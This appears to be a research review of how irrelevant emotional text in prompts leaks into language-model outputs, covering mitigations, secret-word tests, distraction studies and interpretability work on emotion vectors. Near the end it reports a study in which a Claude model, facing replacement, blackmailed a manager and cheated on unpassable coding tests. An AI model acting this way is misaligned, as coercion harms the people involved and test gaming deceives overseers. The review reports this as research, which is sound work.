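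The two largest falls, both in Llama models on HEXL, may not be improvements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate drops from 0.65 to 0.60, but the p-value also drops, from about 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Both values also drop in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. As with the base Llama models on AEXL, this suggests that shifts towards the inserted sentiment became rarer but larger.

The p-value of 10⁻⁵ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AEXL without the instruction may be a misprint. With the instruction, the p-value is 10⁻²⁷, though the rate rises by only 4 points. The other five tuned models all had p-values below 10⁻³⁰ on AEXL without the instruction. If the 10⁻⁵ is a misprint, it gives no reason to think that this model's shifts are unusually weak.

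Köprü and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from this experiment. In the introduction, they list among their contributions that targeted prompting can mitigate leakage, particularly in instruction-tuned models. In the abstract, they write that prompting cannot mitigate it, and in the conclusion that prompting alone cannot do so reliably. The results in the table contradict the introduction. They support the abstract's claim only for the one instruction tested, which is weak evidence about prompting in general.

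The instruction doesn't identify the irrelevant sentence, and a model that treats the phone call and the painting as one story has no basis for ignoring either. It also refers to "the request", but the AEXL prompts apparently contain no request, only an inserted sentence and an unfinished one.

Köprü and colleagues did not try other wordings, such as quoting the sentence to ignore, asking for a neutral tone, or telling the model that the two sentences came from different documents. They also did not try deleting the irrelevant sentence before the model answers, or training a model to disregard it.

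### Keeping a secret word out of a story

More specific instructions have had larger effects on the leakage of word meanings, though not always the intended ones. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West gave each model a secret word and told it to write a story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word, but a model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of amber-coloured wood, and one with the secret "lighthouse" had an old man climb a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

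The guesser, usually the same model that had written the stories, had to match a secret word to one of two stories, so random guessing would be right half the time. The fifteen secret words make 105 possible pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in both orders and with both words, for 420 guesses per model. They had to reverse the order because some models tend to pick the first story regardless of its content. DeepSeek V3.2 picked it 76% of the time in trials with a single order.

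A second, stronger instruction required the writer to choose an unrelated subject and avoid any themes, imagery or words associated with the secret. The table shows the guesser's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
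| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score far below 50% also reveals the secret, because the guesser is reliably wrong. With GPT-5.4 under the stronger instruction, someone who always chose the story the guesser rejected would be right 91% of the time. The models wrote stories so far from the secret that the other story looked like the better match. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Sonnet set at least ten of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who saw several of its stories could work out the secret from the missing lighthouse.

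The stronger instruction made the secret word harder to name, but it didn't make the model write as if the word were absent. In a separate test, the guesser had up to twenty attempts per story and named the word for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction, but only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Hiding a cue from readers isn't enough to suppress expression leakage, because the aim is a continuation that the phone call hasn't affected.

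Overcorrection could also make a test of mood misleading. If an instruction made a model write cheerfully after bad news, its expression leak rate would fall below 0.5. If the model overcorrected on some prompts and leaked on others, the rate could come out at exactly 0.5, as if the instruction had worked. Similarly, the overall score of 42% for GPT-5.4's secrets is close to chance, but the guesser was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket".

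The ordinary instruction reduced leakage in most models. When the researchers wrote only "Your word is" followed by the word, with no request for secrecy, the guesser was right 97–100% of the time for four of the five models tested without the request. Asking for secrecy lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78% either way. These reductions are probably a poor guide to how well an instruction would suppress leakage from an incidental sentence, because a model that receives a word just before a request for a story can reasonably take the word as a suggested topic. Much of the drop may come from withdrawing that suggestion.

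### Decoys, placement and short jokes

Holtzman and West also told the model the secret word, then asked it to focus on a second, unrelated word without mentioning either. For Llama, the guesser's score on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and the guesser could identify the decoy 71% of the time. The score on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, while Sonnet showed no such transfer. A decoy mostly replaces one influence with another, which is useful for protecting a secret but less useful for removing an unwanted mood. Telling a model what tone to use, instead of what tone to avoid, might reduce expression leakage, but nobody has tried this.

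The results above come from putting the secret in the system prompt, where a developer sets up the model before the user writes anything. Moving it to the user's message made it easier to identify for all five models tested, and the identification rate for DeepSeek rose from 78% to 94%. In the sentiment experiment, the inserted sentence comes directly before the opening that the model continues, and suppression may be difficult in that position too.

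Short jokes revealed nothing, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for eleven of the fifteen secrets, and an output that stays the same whatever the secret can't reveal it. The smallest Qwen model likewise couldn't leak a house's colour while it kept mentioning a tree in the yard. Longer jokes, with several paragraphs of setup, did leak in several models, up to 72% for Sonnet. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only in Llama, although they were nearly as long as the stories. Leakage therefore seems to depend on how much freedom a task allows as well as on its length.

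All of these scores come from models reading their own stories or those of other models. The researchers report that they can informally tell which stories carry a secret, but they didn't formally test human readers.

### Does a ban backfire?

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, and several researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models. An instruction to avoid something has to name or describe it, so the instruction could put the unwanted idea into the prompt.

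Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment". They either left the prompt unchanged or added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. They tested 17 concepts this way and used embeddings to measure how close each output was to the concept.

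| Added to the prompt | Average similarity to the concept | Outputs naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| an instruction to include it | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| a ban on it | 0.284 | 0% |
| a ban on something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

The researchers compared matched prompts and found that outputs written under the ban were 0.012 closer to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts with no added instruction. This difference is 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is small by convention, compared with 1.02 for the instruction to include the concept. They conclude that the forbidden concept keeps shaping the text even when the model avoids naming it. For example, after a ban on mentioning self-harm, outputs often turned to crisis management and safety planning.

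But outputs written under a ban on white bears were further from white bears than outputs written under a ban on flowers (*d* = −0.26). These figures suggest that adding any ban brings the text slightly closer to the concept, and that banning the concept itself partly reverses this. The expression leak rate has the same weakness when it compares an emotional sentence with no sentence at all, because it cannot separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of adding a sentence.

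The unrelated ban is also an imperfect comparison. Ramnauth and Scassellati removed outputs that named the forbidden concept from the results for this ban, but kept them in the other conditions. This lowers the average similarity under the ban and could account for some of the gap between the two bans. It also means the 0% in the table is partly a result of the method. The results include 375 outputs for the ban and 408 for each of the other conditions shown. If the missing 33 all named the concept, the true figure would be about 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no ban.

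In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a forbidden word. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention" followed by a word, then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of text. But naming a word tends to make it more likely for a while even without a ban, and their main comparison doesn't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of banning it.

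The evidence that a ban can backfire is better for numbers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that firmer instructions to protect a number made the number easier to infer in some commercial models.

None of this explains why the instruction in the sentiment experiment failed, because that instruction didn't name a mood or a subject. A more specific instruction, such as "don't let the angry phone call make the text negative", would name both and could backfire.

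### Secrets and incidental sentences

In principle, a secret word is harder to ignore than an incidental sentence. To follow the instruction not to hint at violins, a model has to take violins into account while it writes. Ignoring the angry phone call is much easier, because once a model has treated the call as irrelevant, it can continue "The painting reveals" as if the call weren't there.

The story task also leaves the setting, characters and plot open, and the secret is almost the only specific thing in the prompt. In the sentiment experiment, the opening already supplies a subject, such as a painting or a piece of music. The general instruction had no measurable effect on the leakage of mood, while the request for secrecy made most secrets harder to identify, even though both differences suggest that an instruction should work better on an incidental mood than on a secret. The models,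 instructions and measures differ between the two studies, so this comparison can't establish whether a mood or a secret is easier to suppress.

The experiment with shops that someone merely walked past showed that leakage occurs even when a model isn't told to pay attention to something. Chen and colleagues therefore call for mitigation methods that take account of the whole prompt, not only what it states about the subject, but they don't test any.

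### Removing or sorting the irrelevant text

No published study appears to have tested a change to training or token selection against either kind of leakage. Smilga leaves mitigation to future work. Mann and colleagues suggest adjusting the small parts of a model that make forbidden words more likely, but haven't tried it. The methods with published results all change what the model reads or what it does before answering, and their developers tested them on related problems.

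One method deletes irrelevant text instead of asking the model to ignore it. In Weston and Sukhbaatar's *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model first rewrites the prompt without the parts that would harm the answer, then answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. According to a summary in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this method improved results on factual questions, mathematical word problems and longer texts when the prompts contained opinions or irrelevant information.

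Perfectly deleting the irrelevant emotional cues would turn every test prompt back into its control prompt, so the leak rate would be about 0.5 by construction. The first step would be difficult, since a model that treats the phone call as part of the story would keep it. The model might also delete relevant details, such as a bereavement that a user mentions before asking for help with a funeral.

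Chatbots that remember their users have a similar problem, because they insert stored facts from earlier conversations into later prompts, where many are irrelevant. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 200 cases in which stored facts had no bearing on the question, and found a median failure rate of 53%. They had searched for cases that cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, then grouped the stored facts by area of life instead of presenting them as one list. The best version of this method reduced leakage by an average of 8.8% across seven models.

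In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), asking the model to reason about whether it needed the stored information before answering had a much larger effect in one case. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. GPT-5.4-mini already scored 96.5 and reached 100.

The same step did much less to reduce influences that the answer doesn't explicitly mention. Stored preferences also narrowed the range of the models' answers, and on this measure the step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score only from 39.1 to 45.4, compared with 86.5 with no personal information. Expression leakage is closer to this narrowing, because a continuation can turn gloomy without mentioning the phone call.

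## Emotional wording in front of real questions

A sum or a medical question has a correct answer, unlike an open-ended prompt such as "The painting reveals". An emotional sentence in front of the question might make the answer less accurate, or it might change only the tone. Expression leakage is a change in tone, but most experiments on real questions have measured accuracy.

### One emotional sentence before a test question

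*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to that of HEXL. The study took questions from six standard test sets and put a first-person sentence before each question, expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, with instructions to use five to eight words and not change the question's facts. For example, a question about how someone could save money for a holiday begins "Oh my god, this makes me so freaking happy!" in its happy version and "I feel like crying over this mess." in its sad version. Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the questions, always picking the most likely next token.

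Accuracy hardly changed. The paper gives exact figures only for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers also ran a fourth model, GPT-OSS, on this set and tried rewording the problems for each emotion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six emotions.

| Model | Original problem | Emotional sentence in front | Problem reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
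| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 93.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 90.5 |

In the three main models, the largest change from any single emotion was 0.45 points, or about six of the 1,319 problems in the test set. GPT-OSS was a little more sensitive and lost 1.8 points after an angry sentence. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference.

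Rewording the problem lowered scores by 3 to 4 points, far more than putting an emotional sentence in front of it did. Surprised rewordings lowered scores the most in every model, but the researchers didn't report results for an unemotional rewording for comparison. The surprised tone itself may have caused the drop, or the rewording may have made the problems harder to follow.

Most changes were also close to zero on the other five test sets, except SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. Accuracy varied more there, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. An emotional sentence is harder to dismiss as irrelevant when the question is about people's feelings and intentions.

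On medical exam questions, strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" had only a small and inconsistent effect. Sentences written by four graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o, though this check used one model and 219 questions. With so few questions, accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the check could have missed a modest difference.

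Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. On five test sets, its choices did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. They conclude that different questions benefit from different emotions, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because a network that learned only the best single emotion for each test set would also beat the average.

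These results provide almost no evidence about tone, because the scoring checks only whether the final number or option is correct. A correct answer would get the same score with or without an opening expression of sympathy. The researchers acknowledge that effects may be larger in open-ended writing, where style matters as well as correctness.

### Irrelevant facts do more damage

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school maths problems and found that models' accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, whereas a similar instruction had no measurable effect in the sentiment experiment. The question at the end of a maths problem determines which facts matter, so the model has some basis for following the instruction, which it lacks when the prompt is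 only the opening "The painting reveals".

The models in that study are now old, but some later ones have the same weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), all six models became less accurate as researchers added irrelevant statements to maths problems. On problems that needed five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the steps right with one irrelevant statement and 19% with fifteen. The decline was steeper for problems that needed more steps.

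In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven sets of tasks. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random document, 62.5 with the chat history and 48.0 with the misleading passage.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, overstates the drop in performance. It comes from a small DeepSeek model and uses the harmonic mean, an average that gives great weight to the lowest scores. One of that model's eleven scores fell to 0.8 out of 100, which sharply lowered the harmonic mean. The model's ordinary average fell by about 45%, which is still a large drop.

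Other models handle irrelevant text well. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow a four-step chain of logical rules mixed in with irrelevant ones. Most models' accuracy remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some models still made no errors with 128. The accuracy of one reasoning model, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64 rules. Neither larger models nor reasoning models were consistently better at ignoring the extra rules.

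Emotional sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess" probably do so little harm on maths problems because they are short and give the model nothing to calculate with. A stray fact such as "Tom's uncle owns 12 boats" (an invented example) contains a number that a model could mistakenly add to the total, and a random document or chat history may fill most of the prompt.

### Patients who write in a different tone

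Medical advice is a harder test, because emotion is often mixed with the symptoms. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models' treatment recommendations varied more with a patient's style of language than clinicians' did. For a more detailed comparison, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o reword posts from a medical forum on Reddit and messages to cancer doctors. One version added emphasis, such as "really" or "very", and another added hedges, such as "maybe" or "I think".

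Five models and a panel of physicians decided whether each patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original message. Because rewording a message might change the medical facts, they also ran the comparison on only those cases where the rewording did not change the physicians' majority decision. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the three decisions.

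| | More emphatic | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.8 | −16.2 |

The physicians' row overstates their stability, because choosing cases where their majority didn't change almost guarantees a stable result. On all the Reddit posts, their accuracy fell by 5.0 points with the emphatic wording and 2.9 with the uncertain wording. MedGemma's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because the model had the lowest accuracy on the original messages.

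The errors went in both directions. One patient described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. None of the five models recommended a test for the original message, but all five did when the patient sounded less sure. Another patient, who had cancer, reported pain and difficulty swallowing. The hedged version added little more than the words "some" and "likely", yet four of the models stopped recommending both a visit and a test, which the physicians considered necessary.

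Gourabathina and colleagues found that changing or removing the patient's gender did about as much damage as changing the tone, so their results don't establish that emotion disrupts medical judgement much more than it disrupts arithmetic. On the Reddit posts, average accuracy across the five models fell by 8.2 points when they changed the gender and 9.0 when they removed it, compared with 9.4 for the emphatic wording and 8.5 for the uncertain wording. GPT-4o lost somewhat more from the changes in tone, but DeepSeek lost more from the changes in gender.

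Much of the loss may therefore come from the rewording itself, as the results on reworded maths problems also suggest. A reworded version that kept the original gender and tone would help separate the effect of rewording from the effects of gender and tone. The models gave only yes-or-no answers, so the study can't show whether a worried message leads to a more worried reply.

### Rewriting the request itself

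In *Prompt Sentiment*, Vishal and Sagar Gandhi of Joyspace AI rewrote 500 prompts in positive, neutral and negative versions and gave them to five models. Factual accuracy was 92.3% for neutral prompts, 89.7% for positive ones and 84.5% for negative ones. The paper reports falls from the neutral score of 2.8% and 8.4%, which are relative changes equal to 2.6 and 7.8 percentage points.

The paper gives little evidence for these figures. It doesn't report accuracy for each model, the number of replies scored or any margin of error. The methods section describes automatic fact-checking, but the results section also mentions human annotation without explaining it. The models, including Claude 1.3 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

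The figures also don't show leakage from irrelevant text, because the emotion is part of the request. One of the paper's neutral prompts is a request to discuss economic policies in 2024, and its negative counterpart is "Why are 2024 policies failing?" Since the second prompt is a request for reasons the policies are failing, a one-sided answer follows the user's instructions, and a fact-checker might well mark it down for accepting the premise. A test of leakage would need to keep the neutral question and put unrelated bad news in front of it.

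The same objection applies to the paper's results on tone in different kinds of writing. Essays and blog posts written from positive prompts were also 8.1% longer than those from neutral prompts, and replies to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter.

### Effects on tone

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, measured both accuracy and something close to tone in GPT-4o mini. They wrote 17 prompt additions expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement, and had the model generate 415 more.

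The accuracy test used factual questions that could include a user's tentative wrong guess, such as that nitrogen is the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. The emotional additions changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +2 points. But accuracy without any addition varied from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, so even the largest effect could be noise.

In the sycophancy test, GPT-4o mini responded to arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without an emotional addition, then judged which of its two replies was more positive. The score is the share of comparisons in which it picked the reply to the emotional prompt, and 0.5 means no difference. It is similar to a leak rate for positive sentiment. A more positive reply isn't necessarily flattering or dishonest, so the score is better read as a measure of tone than of sycophancy. The table shows the average across the three kinds of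 material.

| Emotion | Hand-written additions | Generated additions |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Insecurity | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive additions make the model more sycophantic and that negative ones barely matter, but their figures don't fit this well. Generated additions expressing insecurity had the largest effect, making the reply less positive in about three quarters of the comparisons. Hand-written encouragement scored slightly below 0.5. Anger had little effect, so the model wasn't simply matching negative prompts with negative replies.

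The evidence is limited because one model generated most of the additions, wrote the replies and judged them. The researchers report no significance tests and don't say whether they varied the order in which the judge saw the two replies. Some additions also addressed the model, such as one expressing doubt that it could solve the problem. A more subdued reply to that might be reasonable.

Their third measure, toxicity, doesn't show whether emotional wording changes the replies, because they appear to have rated only the prompts. Every emotion, including anger, lowered the rating slightly, perhaps because adding a mostly harmless sentence to an offensive text dilutes it.

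A chatbot's tone can also move away from the user's. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) reports that GPT-4 tended to answer negative prompts in an upbeat way ("emotional rebound") and avoided negative replies even where they would have suited the context (a "tone floor"). On sensitive topics, the effects of the user's tone disappeared. If irrelevant bad news also led to upbeat replies, it would lower the expression leak rate in the same way as an instruction that makes a model overcorrect.

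The studies of tone therefore show that emotional wording can change a reply, but they differ on the direction of the change. Sentence completion gives more consistent results, perhaps because a model continuing an unhappy story has no user to comfort, whereas a chatbot may respond to an unhappy message by trying to cheer the user up.

### Why accuracy can hold steady while tone changes

An emotional sentence can clearly change the tone of a reply while having only a small effect on its accuracy, because a question may have only one correct answer but many acceptable ways of expressing it. Suppose the sentence multiplies the odds of a particular option by 1.5 (the numbers here are invented). A wrong answer that had a probability of 5% now has about 7%. The correct answer is still much more likely, so a model that always picks the most likely option gives the same answer as before. But if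 a gloomy wording and a neutral one each had a probability of 50%, the gloomy one now has 60%, and the model picks it. A reply of several sentences involves many choices between wordings that are about equally likely.

Emotional wording should therefore affect accuracy most when a model assigns nearly equal probability to two answers. This fits the more variable results on social questions. It may also explain part of the instability in medical advice, where the choice between staying at home and seeing a doctor is often close.

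Researchers also score the two outcomes differently. A leak rate counts even a tiny rise in the inserted sentiment, while accuracy changes only when the answer does. If the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.95 to 0.93 on every question, a measure built like the leak rate would show an effect every time, but accuracy might not change. An average leak rate of 0.71 and a change in accuracy of a tenth of a point could therefore reflect influences of similar strength.

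None of these studies put an irrelevant emotional sentence before a question and scored the same reply for both correctness and sentiment. Zhao and colleagues' prefixes would suit such an experiment. A model could briefly explain each answer in writing, and researchers could check the answer against the key and run a sentiment classifier on the explanation. They would also need an unemotional prefix of the same length as a control.

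## Evidence from inside the models

To explain expression leakage, Köprü and colleagues point to self-attention and training, which they think can strengthen or weaken the influence of emotional words, but they measured neither. Other researchers have located signals of sentiment and emotion inside language models, and some have altered those signals and seen the output change. None used leakage prompts, so their results support an explanation of leakage only indirectly.

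### How attention connects two sentences

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, then a second step processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens.

Take the prompt "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals". At the token "reveals", the attention step gives every token so far a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

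w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Here s_j is the score of token *j* and w_j is its share. The step then combines information from all the tokens in proportion to their shares. Suppose there were only three tokens, with invented scores of 2 for "painting", 1 for "reveals" and 0 for "angry". Their shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A lower score would shrink the share of "angry" further, but never to exactly zero. The model completely blocks only the tokens that come later in the text.

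Each layer has many attention heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel with different scores. Nothing in the calculation marks a sentence as irrelevant to the request. A model can learn to give irrelevant sentences tiny shares of attention, but only if its training rewards that.

Attention has to be the route for leakage in these models, because the test prompt differs from the control prompt only in the inserted sentence and no other step could carry that difference to the opening. Identifying the route explains little, since it leaves open the harder question of what attention carries. It could be a general signal that the text so far is negative, or specific content, such as a woman with troubles at home, from which a dark secret follows without any separate signal of mood. The experiment in which a decoy word partly displaced a secret one suggests that an instruction can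 redirect this influence, but it concerned content and included no measurements inside the models.

If a general signal causes the leakage, the model must encode the inserted sentence as negative, that encoding must reach the unrelated text that follows, and it must make negative words more likely there. Researchers have evidence for each step, though from different models and tasks.

### Reading emotion with a probe

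A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. If the probe can identify angry messages from the activations alone, the activations contain information about anger.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* applied probes to four Qwen3 models and to the three Llama sizes in the leakage study. It used about 400,000 short texts: Reddit comments, comments that a model rewrote to add emotion, and posts that a model invented. Qwen3-32B labelled each text as neutral or as one of six emotions. Some labels are plainly wrong. For example, the paper presents the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as sad.

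The table shows how often the probes agreed with the labels at different depths in two of the models. Guessing would give about 14%.

| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| before the first layer | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| a quarter | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| half | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| three quarters | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| final layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The bottom four rows are good evidence that information about emotion moves between tokens. The probes use only the last token of the input, which is apparently the same formatting marker for every message, so at the start of the network their accuracy can be no better than chance. Any information about emotion that they detect deeper in the network must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

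As the tuned Llama models get larger, the probe's accuracy in detecting emotion at the final layer rises from 74.0% to 77.2%, while the leak rate on AEXL falls. Larger models may therefore encode emotion slightly more clearly but let it affect unrelated text less.

A probe can detect information without showing whether the model uses it. The replies in the same study suggest that models often don't express the emotion they encode. By default, Qwen3-4B gave an angry reply to only 18% of angry messages. When the researchers added the line "You are very emotional", the share of sad messages that received a sad reply rose from 56% to 95%. But the model also gave more sad replies to other messages, so only 15% of its sad replies followed a sad message, down from 50%. Llama-3.2-3B changed in much the same way. The line "You always remain calm and composed" made little difference overall, probably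 because the default tone was already restrained.

A one-line instruction can therefore change the tone of a reply a great deal, whereas telling a model to ignore irrelevant information had no measurable effect on leakage. But these replies answered the emotional messages themselves, so they don't show how well an instruction about tone would suppress the effect of an irrelevant mood.

### Whether the mood reaches the next sentence

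*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* also tested how long the emotion of a user's message stays readable in a model's activations. The researchers had two models write replies of up to 512 tokens, then trained a probe to identify the emotion at various points. It could still do so after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

This would fit the claim that negative sentences leak more than positive ones, but a reply to an angry message is usually about whatever caused the anger. The probe may have recognised an apology or a complaint about a landlord in the reply itself. A test of whether mood carries over has to keep the later text the same while changing the mood of the earlier text.

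In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that emotion. They call the behaviour linked to these vectors "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model has any subjective experience.

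In one test, a user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then adds the same sentence about a big anniversary party. In the early layers, activations on the shared sentence hardly differed between the two versions. In the late layers, the "happy" signal stayed higher after "good", mostly near the start of the sentence and weakly after that. The difference was large again just before the reply.

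This is the best evidence that a mood can carry over from one sentence into identical text that follows. But here the first sentence is relevant to the second, since a party means something different in a struggling marriage, and a good reply should reflect that. Nobody has published the same comparison for unrelated topics, such as an angry phone call and a painting.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. Their vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers suggest that the model uses attention to recall earlier emotions when they are relevant. If so, leakage would occur when the model recalls an emotion that is irrelevant to the answer, rather than because an emotional state persists.

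Sofroniew and colleagues found that recall can also be selective. In 16 scenarios with two people in different moods, mentioning one of them again reactivated that person's emotion but not the other's. If leakage worked this way, an angry phone call to one woman should affect a sentence about her more than a sentence about someone else. Sorting the HEXL prompts by whether both sentences concern the same person would be a simple first check. However, word meanings leaked even from one person to another, so this selectivity may not extend to every kind of influence.

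Older work suggests that a model might store the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that ends it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then had it predict how one of the two feels about a gala. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing the activations at the commas affected the prediction about as much as replacing those at the words before the commas.

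The punctuation mattered more when the researchers added irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference. Changing the full stops had 29% as much effect as changing the phrases before them when no text was added, and 115% as much with 22 irrelevant tokens. In a leakage prompt, the opening directly follows the inserted sentence, so the emotional words probably matter more than the full stop, though both could contribute. The task also differs from a leakage prompt because the model had to retrieve the sentiment to answer correctly.

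### Whether the signal changes the words

To show that an internal signal affects the output, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the prompt fixed. They can add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove it (ablation).

Tigges and colleagues tested the effects of both adding and removing a single direction that separates positive from negative words. One way they found this direction was to subtract the average activations for negative adjectives from those for positive ones. As they added more of the negative direction while GPT-2 continued an enthusiastic film review, the continuations became steadily gloomier. On film reviews that Pythia had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, and removing random directions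 from every token had little effect. These removal tests show that the model uses the direction when it has to judge sentiment, but they don't show that the direction is responsible when sentiment affects something else.

The steering experiment most relevant to leakage is in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), because its main model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is also in the leakage study. They wrote descriptions of everyday events without emotional words and computed a direction for each of six emotions. They then added one direction to the activations at the last token of the user's message. The model expressed the chosen emotion in 91% of cases on new descriptions, without any instruction to be emotional. Adding an emotional signal at one point in the prompt is therefore enough to change the wording of the response.

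Wang and colleagues' ablation results provide less support for this link. Switching off two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion signal inside the model, and switching off up to 128 weakened it little more. But they did not measure the emotion of the generated text in this test. The prompts also asked for the emotion explicitly, so the same neurons may matter less when an emotion comes from an incidental sentence.

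Steering changed Claude's decisions as well as its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario set at a fictional company, where the model learned that a manager was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of attempts. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and weakening the vector lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the vector weakened and about 70% of the time with it strengthened.

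In one programming example, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text. An emotional signal can therefore affect what a model does without changing the sentiment of what it writes. The expression leak rate would miss this effect because it depends entirely on a sentiment classifier.

In all these steering experiments, the researchers chose how strongly to add each emotion direction. The results show what an emotion signal can do at a given strength, but not how strong a signal an irrelevant sentence produces. A sentence about lost keys, for example, may produce a much weaker signal than the one the researchers added.

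### What training changes

There is even less direct evidence for the other half of Köprü and colleagues' explanation, which is training. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* concludes that instruction tuning makes emotion easier to read inside a model. Its figures support this for Qwen3, but the three tuned Llama models scored 2 to 4 points lower than their base versions when the input was plain text. They scored slightly higher only in the chat format. This difference is another reason to find out which format the leakage study used.

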